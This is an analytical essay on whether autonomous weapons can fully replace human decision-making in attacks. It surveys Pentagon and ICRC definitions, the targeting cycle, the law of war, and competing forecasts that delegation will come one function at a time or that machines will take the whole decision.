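# Whether autonomous weapons can fully replace human decision-making

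## The decisions involved in using a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Advances in artificial intelligence have since enabled software to do more in an attack, such as recognise a vehicle in a video feed or steer a drone toward a target after the pilot's radio link has failed. Armies, governments and humanitarian organisations therefore argue about how much of the decision to use force people will hand to machines.

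A single attack involves many decisions, but forecasts about autonomous weapons refer to "the decision" to attack. Many analysts expect machines to take over particular tasks, such as tracking a target or flying the last stretch toward it, while people still judge whom to attack and why. Some expect machines to make the whole decision. Others expect people to keep approving attacks but stop deciding anything, because they will accept whatever the software proposes.

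### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that American forces must follow when they develop and field such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department dropped the word "human" from the older phrase "human operator", but still defines an operator as a person in the glossary.

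A weapon system is semi-autonomous if it is designed to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for possible targets, identify and track them, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and guide the weapon to the target in its final approach. A missile that locks on after launch can also qualify if its crew fires it so that the seeker will probably detect only the targets the operator selected.

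A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not all tanks of a given model. So a drone that hunts for "those six tanks" is semi-autonomous, and the same drone with orders to hunt for any tank of that type is autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes a case that shows how this line can blur in practice. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has selected those targets.

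The Pentagon may soon change these distinctions. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). No revised text appears to have come out by early December.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and attacking targets the critical functions of a weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts from 20 states, describes selecting as searching for or detecting a target, identifying it, tracking it and choosing it. Attacking means using force against the target, or neutralising, damaging or destroying it. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, even if its technology is simple.

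The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that after a person activates the weapon, it strikes whenever its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person does not choose the particular object that triggers the strike, and probably will not know which object it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

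On this view, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines. Governments disagree about how broad the definition should be, but the American and Red Cross definitions both exclude weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen. The Red Cross definition also excludes decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the formal decision to a person.

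Public debate mostly uses different terms, which describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can stop an attack, but the weapon goes ahead otherwise. A human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop attacks once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the three phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

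The usual categories of human control only loosely match official policy and actual use. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, reports that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon also counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it, and the ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised by a human operator who can intervene. The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, markets as able to run a whole mission under supervision, but which operators reportedly use with a person approving each attack.

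### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, from noticing a possible target to checking the attack's effect on it. Soldiers often call this the kill chain; "targeting cycle" is the more neutral name. The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) traces this wording to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force. Fogleman spoke only of finding, fixing or tracking, and targeting; "engage" and "assess" came later.

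*Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* contains the U.S. Air Force's current account of the decisions involved in using a weapon. In the find step, sensors detect something that might be a target. Commanders have to say beforehand what they are looking for, and the Air Force warns them not to send sensors out without an idea of what they may collect.

The fix step turns the candidate into a confirmed target with a known position. Analysts point more sensors at it and estimate how long it will stay exposed. They identify it at three levels: whether it is friend, foe or neutral, what type of vehicle or aircraft it is, and, if possible, what its operators intend to do. The staff then track the target by watching it continuously. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again.

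The step the Air Force calls "target" is often the longest. Staff check the proposed attack against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force). They estimate the damage to civilians and civilian property, decide what effect they want, match a weapon to it, and get approval. In the engage step, they confirm again that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who carries it out. In the assess step, sensors collect evidence of the result, and the staff may recommend a second attack.

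Planned air strikes go through these steps slowly, and the Air Force usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare the orders for a single day of flying. A target that turns up unexpectedly may leave only minutes, so the staff run steps in parallel. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an attack on April 7, 2003, during the Iraq war. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber changed course to attack at 2:48 and had bombed the site by 3 p.m. An armed drone can shorten the process further, because the aircraft that finds the target can also pinpoint its location and fire at it.

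The Air Force publication also shows that the authority to approve an attack varies with the type of strike and target, even when no autonomy is involved. The crew normally has this authority for a strike on the day's plan. For an unplanned strike, it should go to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation. Some sensitive targets require approval from above the commander of the whole campaign. Senior commanders set the priorities and the acceptable level of risk before anyone finds a target. The Air Force worries that staff under time pressure will lose sight of the commanders' purposes and slide into "blind target servicing", which can happen without autonomous weapons.

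### One strike on a truck

Suppose an army has requisitioned a civilian pickup truck to carry soldiers to the front, and the other side wants to hit it with a small explosive drone. According to CSIS, a typical strike of this sort in Ukraine takes three to six people. Each drone has a pilot, an operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

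Together, these people face about eleven decisions of four kinds. Sensing establishes what is there now. Prediction estimates what nobody can observe directly, such as a driver's purpose or the effect of an explosion. A value judgement applies a standard that the facts alone do not settle. Authorisation is permission from someone who has the power to give it and answers for the result.

| Decision | Step | Kind |
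|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of vehicle to attack in this area, and at what risk to civilians | Before the cycle | Value judgement |
| Whether the object on the road is a vehicle, and of what type | Find | Sensing |
| Whose truck it is and what it is doing | Fix | Prediction |
| Whether the truck in the picture is still the same truck | Track | Sensing |
| Whether its present use makes it a lawful target | Target | Value judgement |
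| Who will be close to it at impact, and what the explosion will do to them | Target | Prediction |
| Whether that harm is excessive for what the attack would gain | Target | Value judgement |
| Whether the attack may go ahead | Target and engage | Authorisation |
| Where to steer in the last seconds so as to hit the truck | Engage | Sensing |
| Whether something has changed that should stop the attack | Engage | Value judgement |
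| Whether the strike worked | Assess | Sensing |

The labels are approximate. Deciding whether to break off an attack, for example, involves both sensing that a bus has pulled up beside the truck and judging whether the bus changes the decision. The people involved also don't work through the eleven decisions as a checklist. A pilot may make several of them in a few seconds, and staff officers who never see the truck may have made the first of them a week earlier.

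Still, the breakdown helps identify which tasks a machine has taken over. One speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting recommended examining which parts of the targeting process people have delegated to the weapon, rather than projecting human behaviour onto it. Each delegated function is a bounded task, such as terminal guidance, in which software steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target. Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone could do all the sensing in the table and remain semi-autonomous, provided a person chose the truck as the target. The same speaker warned that if people delegate enough tasks, they risk having delegated the decision to kill, even if no single step looked like that decision.

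### Three meanings of "no human decides"

People who say a weapon acts on its own may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that no person acts at the moment of firing, which is also true of many weapons that count as semi-autonomous. For example, a pilot might mark a truck and then lose the radio link before the drone hits it. The pilot chose the target, even though nobody was in control when the explosive went off.

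A stronger claim is that no person picks the individual target. The C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, is a fair example. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting explained that a commander decides when to switch it on, oversees it while it runs and can switch it off at any time. The computer picks out each incoming round. No officer could have selected that round beforehand, because it was not yet in the air when the system was switched on.

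The strongest claim is that no person sets the aims, rules and limits: whom to fight, which kinds of object to attack, where and for how long, and how much harm to civilians to accept. This is far from true of the C-RAM, because people decided that it should protect a certain base and shoot at incoming munitions.

To replace human decision-making fully, machines would have to make every judgement in the use of force, including what counts as a target and whether an attack is worth the harm it would cause. Many predictions of "full autonomy" describe something less. The CSIS paper favours far more autonomy than American forces have today, but even the genuinely autonomous system it describes, which plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike, needs somebody to give it a goal. The Russian V2U drone, according to an account in Just Security, can reportedly find, select and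 hit targets without an operator. If that account is right, nobody picks the individual target or acts at the moment of firing, but Russian officers still decide where to send the drone and for what purpose.

The ICRC holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even if manufacturers say the machine decides. This is hard to dispute for present weapons, but it means less than it seems to, because a person can launch a weapon while knowing very little about what it will hit.

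None of the three claims covers a fourth situation, in which an officer at a screen glances at a target that software has proposed and approves it. The officer acts just before firing, formally picks the target, and works under rules that other people wrote. The presence of people at these steps does not show whether the officer has decided anything.

### The legal rules an attack must meet

Three rules of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to the strike on the truck. They appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC lists them as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

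Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a pickup truck carrying soldiers qualifies only while it is used that way, and may be a civilian object again after they get out. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected.

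Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the people responsible could foresee when they planned and launched the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Because the rule allows some civilian deaths, someone has to weigh the expected harm against the expected military advantage.

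Precautions in attack are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that keep incidental harm as low as they can. If they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. Where several targets would give a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

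In the table, distinction governs the judgement about the truck's present use, and proportionality governs the weighing of harm against gain. Precautions apply to most of the cycle, from identifying the truck to calling off the strike at the last moment. The ICRC holds that all these duties fall on people, not the weapon. It argues that people using an autonomous weapon must therefore assess, before activating it, every strike it might carry out.

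### What forecasters mean by the near term

Much of the dispute concerns the "near term", but forecasters seldom attach a year to it. The CSIS paper predicts that software will "soon" select and engage targets with no operator in the loop and will "eventually" handle decisions across the whole targeting cycle. It gives no date for either prediction, and the closest it comes is a recommendation that the Pentagon build the coordinating software in less than a decade. The ICRC lists trends, including drone swarms and a widening range of targets, also without dates.

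General Fogleman made a more exact forecast in 1996. He expected that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the Earth. That period has ended, so anyone can now check his forecast against the record. His forecast was about sensing, and he did not address who would judge whether a moving object deserved to be attacked.

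When an author gives no year, it seems fair to read "near term" as the next ten years at most, roughly the time today's prototypes would take to enter service. Recent wars and weapons can provide evidence for or against a forecast over that period, but much weaker evidence about what will happen "eventually", because no war fought this decade could refute such a forecast.

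## The case for expecting delegation one function at a time

Analysts who expect people to keep the main judgements in war often argue from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, hold that AI makes one part of a decision easier to produce and so raises the value of the other parts, including those that people supply. On this view, armies that rely more on AI will also depend more on people. Goldfarb and Lindsay published a first version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

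### Four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are what an organisation has observed about the situation. Prediction means using those data to fill in what it has not observed. This includes both forecasting and recognising a tank in a blurred photograph, so it covers much of what counted as sensing in the breakdown of the truck strike. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Action means carrying out the choice. They argue that nearly every impressive achievement of AI up to 2020 was in prediction.

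Lindsay gave an everyday example in his 2023 article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Forecasting software can give the chance of rain, but it can't determine whether you should take an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying one.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that prediction and judgement are complements, like bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, an army that can make predictions easily will make many more of them, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth making and what to do about the results.

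An important exception arises when people can state in advance exactly what to do in which circumstances, because a machine can then apply that one judgement to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation in such cases, and expect it to concentrate decisions at the top of the organisation. An autonomous weapon's target profile works this way, since somebody has decided beforehand that whatever matches it is worth destroying. If the circumstances vary too much for anyone to list them, each new prediction needs a new judgement, and more decisions fall to junior people at the scene.

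The two authors therefore sort military tasks by how much good data exists and how clearly people can define the goal:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined judgement | Machines have the advantage. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: a weapon that searches for targets and hits the wrong ones |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work as a team. Example: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage. Example: strategy and command |

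Logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already structured the work, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation of many such tasks. The C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, seems to belong in the same category, although they don't discuss it. Radar measures the path of each round, and everyone at the base agrees that it should be stopped.

Drones and satellites supply more intelligence material than staff can read, so software that sorts it helps a great deal. But the material that matters changes with the mission, and people have to notice when the data no longer fit the question. Strategic decisions lack both good data and agreed goals.

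The forecast is harder to support in the remaining cell, where goals are clear but data are sparse. An order to destroy every enemy tank in an area is clear enough for a machine to follow, but the weapon will follow it even when its sensor data are poor, and may fire on civilians or its own side. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this "automation risk", which is a warning about the consequences, not a prediction that armies will hold back. An army that tolerates such errors, or fights where there are few civilians, could still automate these attacks. The forecast must therefore also assume that something other than the technology will restrain commanders.

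Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue from history. Industrial machines took over movement and firepower, digital networks took over much of the work of collecting and passing on information, and AI is now taking over part of the interpretation. In their account, people moved to other tasks each time. Guided weapons let armies use smaller forces, but choosing targets for those weapons required more complex command. They expect AI to similarly demand more of educated staff and of junior soldiers, who will have to read a local political situation and judge whether the software's data are reliable.

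One possible objection is that a machine could learn to predict judgements too. Given enough records of the strikes that commanders approved and refused, software could estimate what a commander would decide about a new target, and an army could let it act on the estimate. Such data are scarce for strategy, because wars are rare and their hardest decisions have few precedents, but routine strikes in a long war produce many similar decisions and a record of each.

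### What uncertainty does to automation

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who then directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, reached a similar forecast from an engineering perspective in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017). She ranked tasks by the kind of reasoning they need.

Skills, the practised reactions that keep an aircraft steady, are at the bottom. Rules come next, such as the procedure a pilot looks up when a fire light comes on. When no rule fits, people need knowledge to think through possible outcomes. Cummings's example is the airliner that lost both engines after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport in 2009. Its captain had to decide whether he could reach a runway, and landed on the Hudson River instead. Expertise, at the top, adds judgement and intuition. Cummings thought time-critical decisions such as releasing a weapon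 called for it.

Tasks based on skills and rules are the easiest to automate, provided the sensors are good enough. Uncertainty makes a task harder to automate. A drone can navigate with a map, a GPS signal and a radar because the sky is mostly empty, whereas a driverless car has to predict what every nearby cyclist will do.

Cummings thought a drone could plausibly hit a fixed target on a military base without help, and noted that many countries already had missiles that did so. But in 2017 she did not think a drone could yet recognise a particular person in live video and establish that its weapon would kill nobody else. She thought machines were "several years away" from being able to decide whether a specific target met the criteria for an attack.

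Parts of Cummings's case are out of date. The image-recognition software she cited was right 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing among some 22,000 categories of object, and 60 to 70 per cent of the time with 1,000 categories. She also described progress toward knowledge-based reasoning as slow, but by 2023 Lindsay could list AI systems that debugged software and wrote screenplays, and the systems of 2026 handle much longer and less familiar problems. The argument that people will keep making the judgements because machines cannot reason about new situations is therefore weaker today than when Cummings made it.

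Her point about missing information has held up better. However well a machine reasons, it doesn't know who is inside a truck if no sensor has seen them, and the enemy will try to hide them. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an enemy can poison the data from which software learns, and that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. Ryan Badman of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues still count poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-powered weapons in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). But people also have to act on missing information, so it is a good reason to expect machines to make mistakes in war but a much weaker reason to think people would make fewer.

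Lindsay tested the argument against a checklist. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had described eight conditions that suit a task to machine learning:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large sets of examples
- clear feedback on success
- no long chains of reasoning that rest on common sense
- no need to explain the decision in detail
- some tolerance for error
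- a problem that does not change quickly
- no need for physical dexterity

Lindsay found that nearly all of these conditions are hard to meet in war. The exception is tolerance for error, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss, though they accept far less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. He also thought it ironic that if AI speeds up war, as many expect, the problems will change faster and the software will suit them less.

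The condition about chains of reasoning has lost much of its force since 2023. The conditions about examples, feedback and stability have weakened less, because they concern war itself rather than software quality. They also help explain which weapons already work. Lindsay accepts that armies use automated sensors, loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find a target) and armed drones. He argues that military information systems do well when the problem is stable and the organisation has built settled procedures for it.

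### Autonomy by small steps

In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) expected autonomy to enter war "one small automated step at a time". The three lawyers, one of whom had headed the Israeli military's international law department, thought genuine autonomy in weapons would probably stay rare for the foreseeable future, and that armies would adopt it mainly where an operation demanded unusual speed.

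They described what the steps might look like. At first, a robot searches for the signature of a certain enemy weapon and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In a later version, the robot starts the attack itself and the operator can only veto it. Later still, it fires without asking unless it estimates that the damage to civilians will exceed a set level, in which case it waits for approval from a higher authority. Meanwhile, one operator may go from controlling a single weapon to overseeing a whole network of them. Automating the vehicle can also lead to automating the weapon, because the two have to work together.

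Anderson and colleagues saw pressure to automate from both demand and supply. Armies want speed because the faster system usually wins an engagement and because delay sometimes endangers civilians. During the 2011 war in Libya, NATO's crewed aircraft reportedly could not stay over cities long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately, so commanders asked the United States for drones. Meanwhile, civilian companies were developing the robotics and software for their own reasons. Anderson and colleagues also suggested that people who grow up trusting driverless cars may one day demand similar technology in war to reduce its harms.

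Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), fits the picture of gradual, uneven adoption. They collected data on weapons and unarmed military robots, and mapped research projects in China and the ten largest arms-producing countries. They found autonomy in five areas: movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation between systems, and machines' monitoring of their own condition.

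Target-recognition software had existed since the 1970s but still performed much worse in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. Most weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves were defensive. They worked under human supervision and were meant to fire on their own only when people would be too slow. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to have this ability, and people decided beforehand where and for how long they would fly and what kinds of target they could attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats to focus on how autonomy changes human control instead of on "full" autonomy. Their findings predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are a baseline rather than a guide to current weapons.

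Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis came to a similar view during the war in Ukraine. He wrote soon after the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and expected the weapons' effect to be "slower and patchier than often assumed" because armies mostly add autonomy to particular functions or sub-systems. He thought machines would take on attacks mainly where good training data exist and military targets are easy to tell from civilian ones, as in strikes on air defences and combat between aircraft. He predicted a larger shift in surveillance, jamming, decoys and resupply.

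Some of his reasons are physical. A drone that does its own computing needs more battery power, which reduces its range, speed or payload. Others are organisational. New weapons bring little advantage until an army has worked out how to use them, and this takes longer in an alliance such as NATO, whose members have different equipment, training and policies.

Borsari, however, reserves the term "full autonomy" for weapons that learn and change their own rules, and he saw no evidence that anyone had used one in battle. The Israeli Harpy does not meet his standard. It can circle for up to nine hours and attack radars without supervision, but a person chooses the area and the range of radio frequencies beforehand. It still seems to count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, so readers who know only that definition could think Borsari denies that weapons like the Harpy exist.

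The larger difficulty is that a series of small steps has no natural stopping point. Anderson and colleagues say that weapons may eventually reach full autonomy, where the human role after activation is "vanishingly small". They also call the line between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one thin and unstable in practice. Their argument supports a forecast about the next several years much better than one about where the process ends. Even at the end of their sequence, people would still activate the weapon and give it a purpose, so it would fall well short of fully replacing human decision-making.

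### Restraints that better software would not remove

Supporters of the forecast point to several restraints on armies that would remain even if the software improved. These restraints supply the premise missing from Goldfarb and Lindsay's table.

Officers like to be in control. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that military personnel often distrusted the safety and reliability of autonomous systems, and that some saw them as a threat to their professional ethos. Cummings gave the example of the X-47, which the US Navy intended as an autonomous fighter and bomber but then planned to use as a refuelling tanker, even though it had done well in many trials at sea. She also noted that the US Air Force was considering building more F-22 fighters, which cost $68,362 an hour to fly, instead of buying more Predator drones, which cost $3,679 an hour. She thought many officers accepted drones in a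 supporting role but not in the most prestigious jobs. The mass use of armed drones in Ukraine suggests that this kind of reluctance can weaken quickly once a war starts.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that helps with strategic decisions, and he reported the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once, to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers trusted AI more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was more precise, if people kept some control over it and if it was subject to international oversight. Lushenko concludes that the results contradict earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically, but officers may act differently under pressure than their survey answers suggest.

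Testing is another restraint on delegation. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that armies lacked procedures for verifying systems that learn or adapt. Cummings doubted that defence companies could afford the engineers to test such systems properly, since their sector spent only about 15 per cent as much on research as the information and communication sector.

The problem is older than machine learning. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of the battle. Armed forces usually repair faulty software in the field, and Parnas described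 programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

This is a strong argument against automating rare decisions with enormous stakes. It applies less to cheap drones in a long war, because crews can watch them fail and their makers can change the software before the next attack.

Commanders also have to answer for mistakes. Lindsay points out that they expect subordinates to explain their decisions, and that a court martial may examine controversial ones. Lushenko suggests that if a war went badly after leaders had followed a machine's advice, they could face anything from censure to removal from office or command. He infers this from other research on leaders and war, and his survey did not test it. Fear of blame should make leaders want a person's approval on record before an attack, but it gives them less reason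 to care how much thought went into that approval.

The best recent evidence suggests that public opinion, often cited as another restraint on governments, is only a weak one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from the mildest, analysing satellite images to find supply routes, to the most extreme, a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

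The autonomous defence system had the least support in all nine places. Support fell as uses became more lethal and more automated, and it fell most sharply when lethal force came without human oversight. Yet the system's average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89), so the average respondent in the other eight places did not reject it. The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more principled opposition. They did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

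Attitudes to AI in general predicted the answers best. People who thought AI would benefit society were much more likely to support its military uses, and people with hawkish foreign policy views were somewhat more likely to do so. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the autonomous defence system, but was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. One explanation the researchers offer is that these people expect other countries to build such systems anyway. If so, fear of AI may push governments toward autonomous weapons, but the survey can't show whether this explanation is right.

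Opposition to autonomous weapons may also depend on how well they perform. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a survey experiment in which Americans' attitudes to these weapons varied significantly with how error-prone they believed them to be compared with human-operated weapons. A government that could show its autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes might therefore meet less resistance.

### Do most analysts believe this?

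Nobody appears to have published a poll asking military analysts how much of the decision to use force they expect machines to make, or by when. Without such a poll, the claim that most of them expect delegation one function at a time has no direct support.

Surveys of officers come closest, but they measure trust and preferences rather than what officers think will happen. Lushenko asked what makes officers trust AI. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports that students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course, surveyed in 2023 and 2025, strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed on the loop. That preference is fairly permissive, since a human on the loop does not have to approve each attack.

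The claim therefore rests on works by Goldfarb and Lindsay, Anderson and his co-authors, Cummings, Boulanin and Verbruggen at SIPRI, and Borsari at CEPA. These authors come from several disciplines, which supports the forecast. But there are few of them, Lindsay wrote or co-wrote three of the works, and all of them wrote in English for Western readers. Chinese and Russian analysts may expect something different.

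Some prominent writers don't expect delegation to happen one function at a time. Kenneth Payne, a British military scholar, expects AI to change the nature of war by bringing non-human decision-making into it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has written that autonomous drones will eventually replace soldiers and crewed artillery altogether. The CSIS paper predicts that software will "soon" select and engage targets, but it is hard to classify because it still leaves people to set the goals. The evidence supports saying that many analysts expect delegation by function, but not that most do.

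Some of the statements are also as much advice as forecast. Georgia Tech, announcing Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2022 article, wrote that judgement is where humans "must intervene", which could mean either that machines will be unable to work without humans or that armies should not try to make them do so. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes ways for officers to assess whether a system helps them reason under uncertainty. Pfaff argues that armies will gain an advantage from systems that preserve human responsibility, and not "from replacing military judgment with faster computation", but an army could disagree with that advice or ignore it.

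## The case that machines will take the whole decision

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think an army that insists on human judgement in fast combat will lose to one that does not. In three essays, the last published in September 2024, they argued that the United States should develop "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal or other high-stakes decisions under great uncertainty without waiting for a person. They call the arrival of such systems "probably inevitable".

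Others make similar forecasts for different reasons. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller expects autonomous weapons to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Several strategists expect rivalry between states to push people out of the decision, even if no state wants that.

### Why adding a person could make a system worse

Hill and Gerras are attacking a view they call "humans with AI", in which software advises and people make the important choices. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the essay of September 12, 2024 that contains most of their argument, Hill and Gerras (2024) break this view into four steps:

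1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot and will not replicate.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people cannot and will not replicate.
3. People and machines together have more abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore people and machines working together will outperform either working alone.

Hill and Gerras object mainly to the last step. They grant, for the sake of argument, that people sometimes decide better than machines, but they deny that a battle between AI-enabled forces will leave people enough time to do so. A team can have an ability and lack the time to use it, just as a hospital with a brilliant surgeon will lose patients if they all have to wait for her.

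Hill and Gerras also doubt the first step. *Meat Versus Machines*, the opening essay, examines the claim that experienced officers have an intuition software cannot match. The psychologist Gary Klein found that veteran firefighters match a new fire to ones they remember and quickly settle on a plan, often a very good one. But Paul Meehl, another psychologist, found that even crude statistical formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as clinical experts. Hill and Gerras explain the difference with three conditions from Daniel Kahneman. Intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular, the expert has practised in it repeatedly, and feedback is quick and clear, but war seldom meets any of these conditions.

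This argument also counts against machines. Kahneman's conditions closely resemble some on Lindsay's checklist for machine learning, which also calls for many examples, clear feedback and a stable problem. Hill and Gerras answer that newer AI systems need far fewer examples, and that a machine can survive mistakes that would kill an officer and then learn from them. That seems right for drones, which armies lose in large numbers and can study afterwards. Their answer is much weaker for decisions such as when to launch an offensive, which commanders make only a few times in a war.

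### The bottleneck and the ways around it

The title of the September 12 essay refers to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When they fall behind, they eat some and stuff others into their hats and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras expect officers in an intense war to fall behind on the decisions they have to make. As sensors multiply, armies field more autonomous systems, and the networks connecting them become more complex, decisions arrive faster and are harder to make. Suppose software proposes a target every 20 seconds and an officer needs a minute to check each one. After an hour, 120 of the 180 targets are still unchecked. Some of those have moved, so even a careful approval may send a weapon to an empty road.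 Units that depend on the officer's answer also fall behind, and their own decisions go out of date.

The officer can ask for help, but everyone else is overloaded too, and giving up goes against military culture. Hill and Gerras therefore expect officers to improvise, and they describe three ways of doing so.

Officers may bundle decisions, for example by approving a whole package of strikes at once, and they then know less about each strike. The army may still describe them as "in the loop" (deciding on each strike), but in practice they are only "on the loop" (supervising and able to intervene).

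Officers may also skip the checks that procedure requires and defer to software that was meant to inform their decision, so the software ends up making it. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who described doing this with Lavender, a system that proposed bombing targets in Gaza.

Or officers may alter the settings without permission. They could lower the priority of some decisions so that they pass to someone junior, give themselves longer to respond, reduce the information on the screen to a summary, or let the software handle more cases alone. Each change shortens one officer's queue but may disrupt other units that rely on the old setting. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small errors spread quickly through complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

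The evidence for this account is thin. Apart from general psychology and a television comedy, it consists mostly of two quotations from users of Lavender. All three improvisations describe people who keep their posts but stop deciding. To predict that machines will replace those people, Hill and Gerras must also assume that armies will notice the human check has become worthless and then remove it. But commanders who fear blame have a reason to keep a person's signature on the order even if it no longer means much.

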